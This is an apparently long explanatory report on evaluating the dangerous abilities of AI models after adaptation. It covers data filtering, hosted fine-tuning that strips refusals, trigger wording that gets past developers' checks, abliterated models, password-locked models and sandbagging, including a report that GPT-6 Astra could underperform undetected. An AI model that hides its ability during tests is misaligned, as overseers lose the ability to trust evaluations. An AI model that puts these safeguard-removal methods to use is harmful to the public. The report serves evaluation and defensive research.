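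Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on a small set of related viruses. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model had generalised to the kind of virus that the filter had removed. The researchers measured this using perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next item in a sequence. For DNA, perplexity is 4 if the model guesses blindly among the four letters and 1 if it predicts every letter correctly with certainty. Evo 2's perplexity on the filtered viruses fell to about the level it had on harmless sequences from its original training.

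The team also used linear probing to look for knowledge that had survived the filter. This method fits a simple formula to a model's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, the probes predicted how mutations affect a virus about as well as ESM2-650M, a model trained without such filtering. ESM2-650M is a different and much smaller model, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a copy of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, which would have shown what the filter changed.

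The recovered abilities were also modest. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of around 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, between predicted and actual mutation effects. They consider this correlation, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, far too low for reliable misuse. Their data on virulence, a virus's ability to cause disease, covered only influenza A.

### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast comes from the units used to measure the attacks. The attack on the language models was 200 times as long as the one on Evo 2 when measured in steps, but in time on a single H100, the difference is about nine hours versus less than one. The units can't explain all of the contrast, however, because the language models were still resisting at the end of the longer attack.

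The most likely reason for the rest is how much of the missing knowledge a model can work out from what remains. Many facts about biological weapons can't be inferred from one another, so an attacker has to supply each one. Genomes share far more structure. Related viruses have similar genes, so a model that already handles DNA well can learn a lot about one virus from its relatives.

The breadth of the filter probably mattered too. Casper and colleagues read the existing studies as showing that filtering out a whole field of science gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. Evo 2's filter removed one group of viruses from training data that covered a vast range of other biology. OpenAI's partial filtering of the biology data for gpt-oss seems to have given little protection either, though close comparisons are difficult because developers filter in different ways.

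The studies also used different standards for success, so their results conflict less than the headline numbers suggest. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model answered questions correctly, while BioRiskEval's 50-step result measures how well a model predicts sequences. A filtered language model might learn to predict biothreat text much better within 50 steps and still get the answers wrong. Likewise, Evo 2's low perplexity doesn't mean that it could help someone design a virus.

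Nobody appears to have run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could train several language models with filters of different widths, fine-tune each on material closely related to what its filter removed, and plot perplexity and correct answers against the number of fine-tuning tokens. If the narrowly filtered models recovered quickly on both measures, the width of the filter would be the main cause of the contrast. If perplexity recovered quickly for all the models and correct answers for none, the choice of measure would explain most of it.

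### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because it shares so many skills with defensive security work. Casper and colleagues treat whether filtering can limit a model's hacking ability as an open question. In October 2026, Moonshot AI published figures from an attempt to limit hacking ability this way.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the training after a model's initial training on text. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise as it scaled up this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release but kept the general programming tasks.

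Moonshot measured the effect on its own benchmark, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's scores for four models.

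| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results. If they are accurate, filtering had a small effect. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. An attacker could make up much of that difference by trying more often. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. Five attempts with the released model would then be more likely to produce at least one success than three with the unfiltered one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would still help, but less than this calculation suggests.

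The effect may even be due to chance. All four scores match whole numbers out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the benchmark may contain only 21 tasks, or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the scores of the filtered and unfiltered versions differ by only two tasks. If the two versions were equally able and their outcomes differed on just those two tasks, both tasks would favour the unfiltered version a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro.

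Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, since developers seldom report what a model could do without a particular safeguard. But it compared both versions as it had trained them, so the results show what filtering removed but not how much retraining an attacker would need to restore it.

An adaptation test would fine-tune the released model on security exercises and plot its score against the amount of training, with the unfiltered version's 90.5% as a natural reference line. If the released model reached that line after a few dozen steps, the filtering would have suppressed very little. If it needed thousands of specialist exercises, the filtering would have created real extra work for attackers, and the curve would show how much. The evaluator should give the unfiltered version the same extra training, because an attacker could train it past 90.5%.

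Retraining may restore K3.1 Pro's hacking ability quickly, because the model starts from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and the filtering that Maier describes applies only to later training. The released model also has nearly all of the programming skill that hacking draws on. In this respect it resembles Evo 2 more than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which never saw most of the subject. But OpenAI gained almost nothing by training gpt-oss on security puzzles, so an attacker with a poor set of exercises might also gain little.

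The test also bears on Moonshot's own aim, reported by The Indian Express, of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot supports this by saying K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison uses the model's score as released, but once the weights are public, the relevant score is M.

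News coverage of K3.1 Pro mentions no adaptation test by Moonshot or anyone else. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the weights are on Hugging Face under a licence that permits fine-tuning, so outsiders are now free to attempt one. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s before any training began, which puts the test beyond most academic groups. Outside testers would also lack the unfiltered version unless Moonshot agreed to share it.

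## Models that customers can fine-tune on the developer's servers

Some developers of closed models let customers retrain a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads example conversations, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and the customer uses the changed model through the developer's service. On Microsoft's hosted service, for example, customers can't download a tuned model, and each one is available only to the customer who ordered it.

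The developer keeps controls that it would lose by publishing the weights. It can screen the uploaded data, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, filter the model's answers, check the customer's identity and close the account. An attack that gets past one control may fail at the next, so an evaluator has to test the whole path from upload to use.

### The experiments of 2023

In 2023, soon after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried to use that service to remove the model's refusals (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). The only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat.

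Each model received 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
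| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, raised the rate of harmful answers by less, but the rise is still far too large to be chance. With 330 requests, the 31.8% rate has a margin of error of about five points. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Qi and colleagues used each dataset's prompt both before and after training, so the prompts cannot explain the rise.

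These figures measure the model's compliance with harmful requests, not its ability to carry them out. A score of 5 means GPT-4 rated the answer a clear violation of policy, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked.

OpenAI screened training data at the time, but its screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the examples, it gave all 100 the highest harm score, so better screening was possible. Later research found that screening the data is not enough on its own. Screening also could not have helped with Alpaca or Dolly, which contain nothing harmful.

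### Honest customers who lose safeguards

Qi and colleagues give the example of a customer who fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students. The customer has no bad intentions and trusts the base model's safeguards, but the training weakens those safeguards without anyone noticing. The students can then get answers that the base model would have refused to give.

Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite some of what the model learned about refusing. Training examples that always reward helpfulness may also make the model less likely to refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues saw a similar loss in an open-weight model, even though many of their harmless examples were refusals.

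Testing the base model misses the loss because the customer's training changes the weights afterward. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation of one model does not transfer to versions derived from it. Their argument concerns open weights, but it applies equally to hosted tuning.

Developers can add their own safety examples to a customer's data, but this only partly works. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 such examples into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before training.

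Training on harmless data also consistently weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. An evaluator who reports only an average across subjects could miss a serious failure in one of them.

It is less clear how much the accidental loss of refusals adds to the risk of severe harm. An attacker would have to find a product with weakened refusals, and the developer's filters might still block the answers. The worst case is probably a customer whose honest work is close to a dangerous field. If a biotechnology company tunes a model on its laboratory protocols, the training could both weaken the model's refusals and improve the relevant skills.

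The loss is also hard to measure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that tuned models sometimes respond to safety tests with incoherent text, which automated judges grade unreliably. A judge might count a garbled answer as harmful because it isn't a refusal, or as safe because it contains no usable help. They also found that the verdict on a tuned model can change with the benchmark or judge. They recommend training the model towards a specific skill and measuring that skill alongside safety, so that the test reflects a model somebody would want to use.

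Chance may also affect safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, made from two base models and two datasets, to see whether the scores are repeatable, partly out of concern that a different random seed might change them. An evaluator should therefore tune several copies of a model on the same data and report the spread of their scores.

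### What developers check

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the test covers 13 categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* says that, for the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft screens the data before training and then holds simulated conversations with the tuned model. Customers cannot change the thresholds for either check.

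Neither OpenAI's list nor Microsoft's has a category for biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI's closest category is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts in general, with shoplifting as the example. Microsoft's categories are violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. These checks may catch a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests of all kinds, but they could miss one that has stopped refusing only those about biology.

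A model can also pass after losing some of its safeguards. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 2% of the requests in a category and the threshold is 10%. A tuned model that gives harmful answers to 8% would pass, even though its rate is four times as high. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation after training. The example evaluation measures fluency, so a customer who copied it would not learn whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

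A developer's checks can change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini failed the safety check, although an earlier version trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. If an evaluator tests the service only once, the result could easily be out of date a month later.

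### An independent test of OpenAI's service

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful models and five harmless ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eight harmful models got past OpenAI's existing checks.

Several of the fine-tuned models also looked fairly safe when Egler and colleagues gave them a standard set of harmful requests. They gave harmful answers only when the requests were worded the way their training had prepared them for. Qi and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2023, when one of their tuned models gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary requests but 63.3% of requests containing a signal it had learned to recognise. A developer can therefore pass a harmful model if its tests cover the right subjects but don't use the wording that triggers the harm.

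Egler and colleagues then built an auditor, an AI agent that investigates a tuning job before the customer can use the model. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material. The auditor rated each job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, then calculated how many audits of harmful models would raise an alarm if they allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

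| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard benchmark | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark it could adapt | 47.7% |
| All of these, a summary of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The auditor did best when it could study the data and the models together, because it could use the data to decide what to ask and the model's answers to see what the training had done. This is good evidence for testing the fine-tuning process as a whole.

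The exact percentages are less certain. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, all on the same five models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. With one combination of tools not shown in the table, the auditor caught just 4.2%, although some combinations with fewer tools did much better. Evidently, a few high risk scores for harmless models can change the result greatly. Some of those scores may have been partly right, since harmless training can also weaken safeguards.

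Toh and Jain write that a developer can detect an attack through hosted fine-tuning and revoke the attacker's access. Revoking access works because the tuned model never leaves the developer's servers, but detection is much less reliable. In tests by Egler and colleagues, OpenAI's checks missed all eight harmful models, and the best auditor missed nearly half. The tests did not cover monitoring during use, which might still have caught some of these models later.

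To test the whole path, an evaluator would use ordinary customer accounts to submit both harmful and harmless training jobs, and record whether the developer stopped each one at the upload, at the test of the tuned model or during use. The harmless jobs would show how often the developer turns away honest customers and how often those customers' models lose safeguards. For each model that got through, the evaluator would run the dangerous tasks from the customer's account, with the developer's filters on.

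### Which score applies

A model that a customer has fine-tuned on the developer's servers has changed weights, as in an adaptation test, but its user still has to get past the developer's filters, as in an as-delivered test. Its score therefore usually falls between the as-delivered score (D) and the adaptation score (M).

The invented model with a D of 5%, an R of 40% and an M of 50% illustrates this. Suppose its trained refusals let through a quarter of dangerous requests, and its filters let through half of the resulting answers. One request in eight then gets past both, and because the model is able to do 40% of the tasks, it completes 5% of them. The table shows what happens as a customer's training removes the refusals and then adds dangerous skills.

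| Version of the model | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% (D) | 10% |
| Tuned to comply | 20% | 40% (R) |
| Tuned to comply and trained in dangerous skills | 25% | 50% (M) |

The tuned model is a new product for whoever uses it, so its D is the score with filters on rather than the base model's 5%. Access to fine-tuning raises the score by 15 points, from 5% to 20%, for an attacker who only wants to remove refusals. An honest customer's model would probably fall between the first two rows.

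The example assumes the filters work equally well on every version. A customer might train the model to answer in a form the filters don't recognise, and the score with filters on would then approach the score with them off. R and M are therefore rough upper limits for a hosted model. M may be too high if the developer measured it with its own best training methods, because customers can only use the methods the service offers.

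### Which models customers could tune in 2025 and 2026

The largest developers mostly did not offer hosted fine-tuning of their newest and strongest models. In May 2025 Microsoft's *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* offered tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and promised reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies the tasks for reinforcement learning and a grader that scores the model's attempts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* limits the method to o4-mini. In April 2026 a reply on OpenAI's forum, reproduced in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), said OpenAI's documentation listed no GPT-5 model for tuning.

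OpenAI then began to close the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and that the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI does not give misuse as a reason for the closure.

Microsoft went further than OpenAI did on OpenAI's own service. In May 2026, it announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 for selected customers, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes access as invitation-only. By then GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Inviting customers lets Microsoft decide whom to trust before it sees any data, but independent evaluators also need an invitation.

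Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service. In spring 2026, a customer wrote in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that they were running tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro but could not yet tune any Gemini 3 model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from November 20, 2026. Google Cloud also offers a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models.

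Reinforcement fine-tuning could matter more for M than training on example answers, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. It also requires the developer to screen the customer's grader, which can affect the training as much as the data does. Egler and colleagues tested only training on example answers, and no independent test of the reinforcement fine-tuning services for GPT-5 or Gemini appears to have been published.

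## How much skill, money and data the simulated attacker gets

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can train a model only in the ways the developer allows, but someone who has downloaded the weights is limited only by their skill, money and data. An evaluator running an adaptation test must decide how much of each to assume, and the result holds only for attackers with similar means. Even if a model still fails the dangerous tasks after an evaluator spends a day and $500 adapting it, a team with trained biologists and a million dollars might succeed with the same weights.

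### Four kinds of attacker

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four types. They give no money figures and do not match the types to tests, so the last two columns of the table are estimates.

| Type | What they can do | Test that fits | Rough budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Use published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, without changing weights | As-delivered test with public jailbreaks, plus a test of altered copies already online | A laptop and some spare time |
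| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one server with public tools | Removal of refusals, perhaps with light training on public data (R or slightly more) | Hundreds of dollars |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build good agent software around it | Training in dangerous skills, with a strong scaffold (M) | Tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on private data, and on money and computing comparable to a developer's | Training with a developer's best methods and data (the highest M) | Millions of dollars |

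The budgets are based on a rental price of about $3 an hour for an H100 chip. A server usually has eight of them, so a skilled developer would pay about $580 to rent one for a day. A professional team that rented 64 chips for two weeks would pay about $65,000, plus salaries. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, with its seven-figure computing budget and in-house training methods, belongs in the last row. Few outside evaluators could run a test on that scale.

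A test that simulates ordinary users should use simple methods. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a February 2026 test in which the AI safety company Alice simulated a lone individual asking several leading models about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The testers used conversation and persuasion but no technical jailbreaks. This reasonably simulates an amateur with a chatbot account, but it doesn't cover one who has downloaded a model with its refusals already removed.

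The line between the first two types is also changing. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told WXXI News that removing a model's guardrails used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. The free program Heretic now does it after two lines of instructions. An evaluator who classed this as a skilled developer's work in 2024 would have to assume that ordinary users can do it in 2026.

### Testing the test on a model with a known secret

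A test understates the danger if the evaluator stops before a real attacker would. The evaluator may use too little training data, tools that are too simple, too few attempts or too short a training run. Evaluators usually can't tell how large the error is, because they don't know the model's true ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models whose true ability they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, for instance, a model with 7 billion weights learned to reproduce the poor answers of one with 1 billion. It would seem incompetent to anyone without the password, although its weights still held the skill.

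They then fine-tuned each locked model without using the password and measured how much of the skill came back:

share recovered = (score after training − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 55% after training, the training has recovered 90% of the hidden skill.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the skill on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject usually restored skill in the others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

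An evaluator may need very little data if the data is good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models overtook Llama 7B but often stayed far below their true ability, and more demonstrations did not help. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions Anthropic drew from its 2024 tests of Claude 3, which it had fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations did not fully restore the model's ability to explain why a piece of code was wrong, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

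Training on a subject the researchers had left unlocked was not very effective. This is a problem for evaluators who want to avoid dangerous training data, because if a model performs below its ability only on dangerous tasks, training it on harmless ones may not raise its performance on the dangerous ones.

An evaluator without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the coding skill this way. The method did worse on maths, because the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. A model that answered with random text produced no correct answers to reinforce.

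Reinforcement learning also takes many attempts. One version of the method ran for 50 rounds of 640 answers each, or 32,000 in all. A computer can check that many programs automatically, but no laboratory could test that many protocols for growing a virus. Trial and error is therefore a realistic way to bring out hacking skill, while evaluators working on biology depend much more on expert demonstrations or on a grader that may be wrong.

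Unlocking these skills was probably easier than drawing out a naturally hidden skill would be. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of the locks by fine-tuning finished models, just after training the hidden skill to a high level. In a small experiment with simple number functions, models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The experiments also cover only skills that the right prompt could reach, so they show how well fine-tuning can measure R but not how far an attacker could raise M by teaching the model something new or giving it better tools.

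Evaluators can still use the method to check their own procedure before testing a model. They can lock a skill in a copy of the model and see whether the procedure recovers it. If it recovers only half of the skill, they have little reason to trust a low score on the real test.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also do badly in a test because it "sandbags", or deliberately performs below its ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that researchers build into a model for study from sandbagging that emerges from the model's own learned objectives or behaviour. Password-locked models are an example of the first kind. Evaluators have a practical reason to worry about the second, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to do so.

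Sandbagging could make a weak test especially misleading. An evaluator who relied on prompts would record a low score, but an attacker who fine-tuned the model for some other purpose might remove the sandbagging without knowing it was there.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of auditors had to work out which models were hiding their ability. For each evaluation, they trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task that the suspect struggled with, and kept the version whose score had risen most. This worked very well on password-locked models, and the auditors correctly identified one called Cedar.

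The same training also raised the scores of some honest models, so the auditors kept suspecting one of them, Baobab, of sandbagging on an evaluation where it had improved by learning from the training. A big rise after training can mean either that the model was hiding a skill or that it learned one quickly. The difference matters for investigating the model's honesty but much less for estimating M, because an attacker who does the same training gets the skill either way.

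Evaluators may be able to expose a sandbagging model with fewer resources than fine-tuning requires. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, altered the internal states of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to match those of an honest reference. They recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance, using only two to five pairs of examples and without changing the weights. However, the alteration that worked depended on how the researchers had made the models sandbag. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is sandbagging, let alone how, might struggle to find the right one.

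All of these successes involve models that researchers built to hide skills. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training easily brought out the hidden skills of earlier models, and describes better-made ones that withstand some prompting and some training. If a real model could hide its ability that well, a short fine-tuning run would give testers false reassurance.

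### When the simulated attacker is too strong

Adaptation tests can also overstate the danger, most obviously by giving the attacker expertise that real attackers lack. One good demonstration, as in the password-locked experiments, seems like very little data, but somebody has to produce it. The auditors who caught Cedar got theirs from Claude Opus 4, on tasks it did not refuse. A novice who wants a correct protocol for a dangerous pathogen may have nobody to ask, and a person who can already write one needs the model less. Wallace and colleagues made the same point about some of their biology data for gpt-oss.

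An evaluator should record who chose the data as well as how much computing the training used. If three virologists spent a month selecting examples, the result applies to attackers with similar expertise. Describing the test only as "$2,000 of fine-tuning" would make the attack sound available to almost anyone.

Choosing the best of many trained versions can also inflate a score. Suppose training achieves nothing and an evaluator tests ten saved versions. If their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Versions from the same run resemble one another, so the real bias is usually smaller. The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

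The larger uncertainty is whether a higher test score makes real harm more likely. In an invented attack with four stages, an unaided person has a 10% chance of completing the first stage and a 20% chance of completing each of the others, so the chance of completing all four is 0.08%. If a model raises the first figure to 50%, a test of that stage will show a gain of 40 points, but the chance of completing the whole attack will rise only to 0.4%. The 40-point gain is a poor measure of the added danger, though the evaluator can't dismiss it, because the attack is now five times as likely to succeed.

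Errors from giving the simulated attacker too much of one resource and too little of another don't reliably cancel out. OpenAI gave its attacker unusually good staff and training methods but rather simple agent software for hacking. The result could overstate what a criminal gang could do and understate what a well-funded team could do a year later.

### One altered copy serves many people

Tse and colleagues argue that how the types of attacker interact matters more than any one type, so an evaluator can't just estimate the number of attackers of each type and test the model separately for each. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users who couldn't have done this themselves can then download it.

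Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times. He is also the source of the download figures for Heretic's models.

Independent counts also show many models offered without safeguards, but they measure different things. WXXI News reported more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in late September more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The second count covers every method of removing safeguards and relies on uploaders' claims, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth over the summer. It also counts repositories rather than distinct models, and one repository can hold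 a compressed copy of what is in another.

WXXI News also reports that abliterated models outnumbered models altered by other methods as of May. If so, there were probably fewer than about 12,000 altered models in total then, and either the number has grown quickly since or the September count used a much looser definition.

These counts mostly concern models with their refusals removed. People publish such models for many reasons, including pornography, security research and a dislike of moralizing responses. None of the counts measures how many models someone has trained to be better at making weapons. The differences between types of attacker therefore shrink much more clearly for R than for M. An evaluator should assume that ordinary users will soon have something close to R for any popular model small enough to run at home. Their access to M depends on whether someone with the skill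 to train such a model is willing to release it.

The downloaded copies may be worse than the version an evaluator makes, because a hobbyist may damage a model while removing its refusals or compress it heavily to fit it on a laptop. Testing a few of the most popular copies would show what ordinary users have today, while a careful measurement of R would show what they could have once someone removes the refusals properly.

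### Tech Against Terrorism's study

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has run the broadest test of models in circulation. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes a pilot, published in July, that put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. Two were open models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The testers asked each question once, in English, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse they had listed.

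For a second edition in October, the group put 627 requests to a larger set of models. It tested 162 and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. CBS News reports that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on how consistently it refused, weighted by the severity of the subject.

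The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models, 60% of those ranked, gave a complete answer. Another 51 gave useful advice, and two passed provisionally. Both were from Anthropic, according to LBC. Headlines that say nearly every model helped terrorists include the 51 that gave useful advice.

Failing a model for a single complete answer is a strict standard, and it gets stricter as the number of questions grows. If all 627 requests counted, a model that gave a complete answer to one request in 500 on average would have about a 71% chance of failing. The standard makes sense for a subject where one good answer could be enough, but the 81 models that failed may range from nearly safe to very unsafe. LBC reports that 24 models gave a complete answer even to a user who had said they intended to cause mass harm.

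All 13 abliterated models failed, which is unsurprising because people make such models to get answers to everything. A model's rank as delivered predicts very little about how it behaves after someone has removed its refusals. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99 as released, and Falcon3 had been among the safest models in the July pilot. CBS News reports that an abliterated copy gave a self-declared terrorist twelve tactics for setting up a fake charity.

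The fall from 97 to 3 measures a change in how readily the model complies, not in how skilled it is. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a newer model with the same score of 3 could be far more useful to an attacker. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its scores show only whether a model supplies the requested answer, not whether anyone could use that answer in practice. To estimate R, an evaluator would also have to check whether the answers were correct.

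The group found almost no sign of terrorists using these models. The exception was a chatbot that a self-described Nazi sold for $14.88, a number neo-Nazis use as a symbol. LBC reports that it answered questions about making explosives and biological toxins. The buyers needed no technical skill, so the case is a small example of one person's altered model reaching people who could not have made it.

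The finding seems to conflict with the group's own incident tracker, which in July listed more than 30 public cases of AI assisting in terrorism, extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. But the tracker covers AI tools of every kind, so many of the cases may involve ordinary chatbots. Evidence about stripped models is also harder to find, because they run on private machines and leave no record with a company. WXXI News mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Still, police often examine suspects' computers after an attack or arrest, so more cases would probably have come to light by now if many plotters had used such models.

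Hugging Face accepts the benchmark as one useful signal among many but disputes some of the conclusions. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", because refusals also block helpful work. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told WXXI News that police might use such models to simulate attacks. The number of altered models in circulation is therefore good evidence that the first type of attacker can get one, but it is not a reliable measure of how many people intend to do harm with it.

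### The largest models

Everything so far applies best to models that fit on ordinary hardware. Tech Against Terrorism found altered versions of an Alibaba model online within a day of its release and ran one on a laptop. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could not run on a laptop. Its weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so a skilled developer with one eight-chip server could not load it.

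Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing and expertise. They are probably right about the expertise, but the computing costs less than it might seem. Five servers with eight chips each would hold the weights. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $120 an hour, or about $2,900 a day, which a professional team could afford for weeks.

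Retraining costs more, because a common way of fine-tuning every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For this model, that would fill 560 H100s and cost about $40,000 a day. A team would need far less memory and money if it trained only a small set of added weights. It would still need people who can keep a training run going across many servers, and would have to rent the machines from a company that might notice how they were being used.

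An attacker without such a team would need someone else to run the altered model and sell access, as the seller of the Nazi chatbot did. If five servers could handle the traffic from a thousand subscribers, they would cost each subscriber about $3 a day. For a very large model, the evaluator's estimate of what ordinary users can get therefore depends less on what they own than on whether anyone will host an altered copy and how quickly someone else can shut it down.

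## How the results are combined in a release decision

A developer that has measured D, R and M still has to decide whether to release the model, and in what form. The scores count differently for closed and open releases, because the developer of a closed model keeps its safeguards between the user and the weights and can change those safeguards later.

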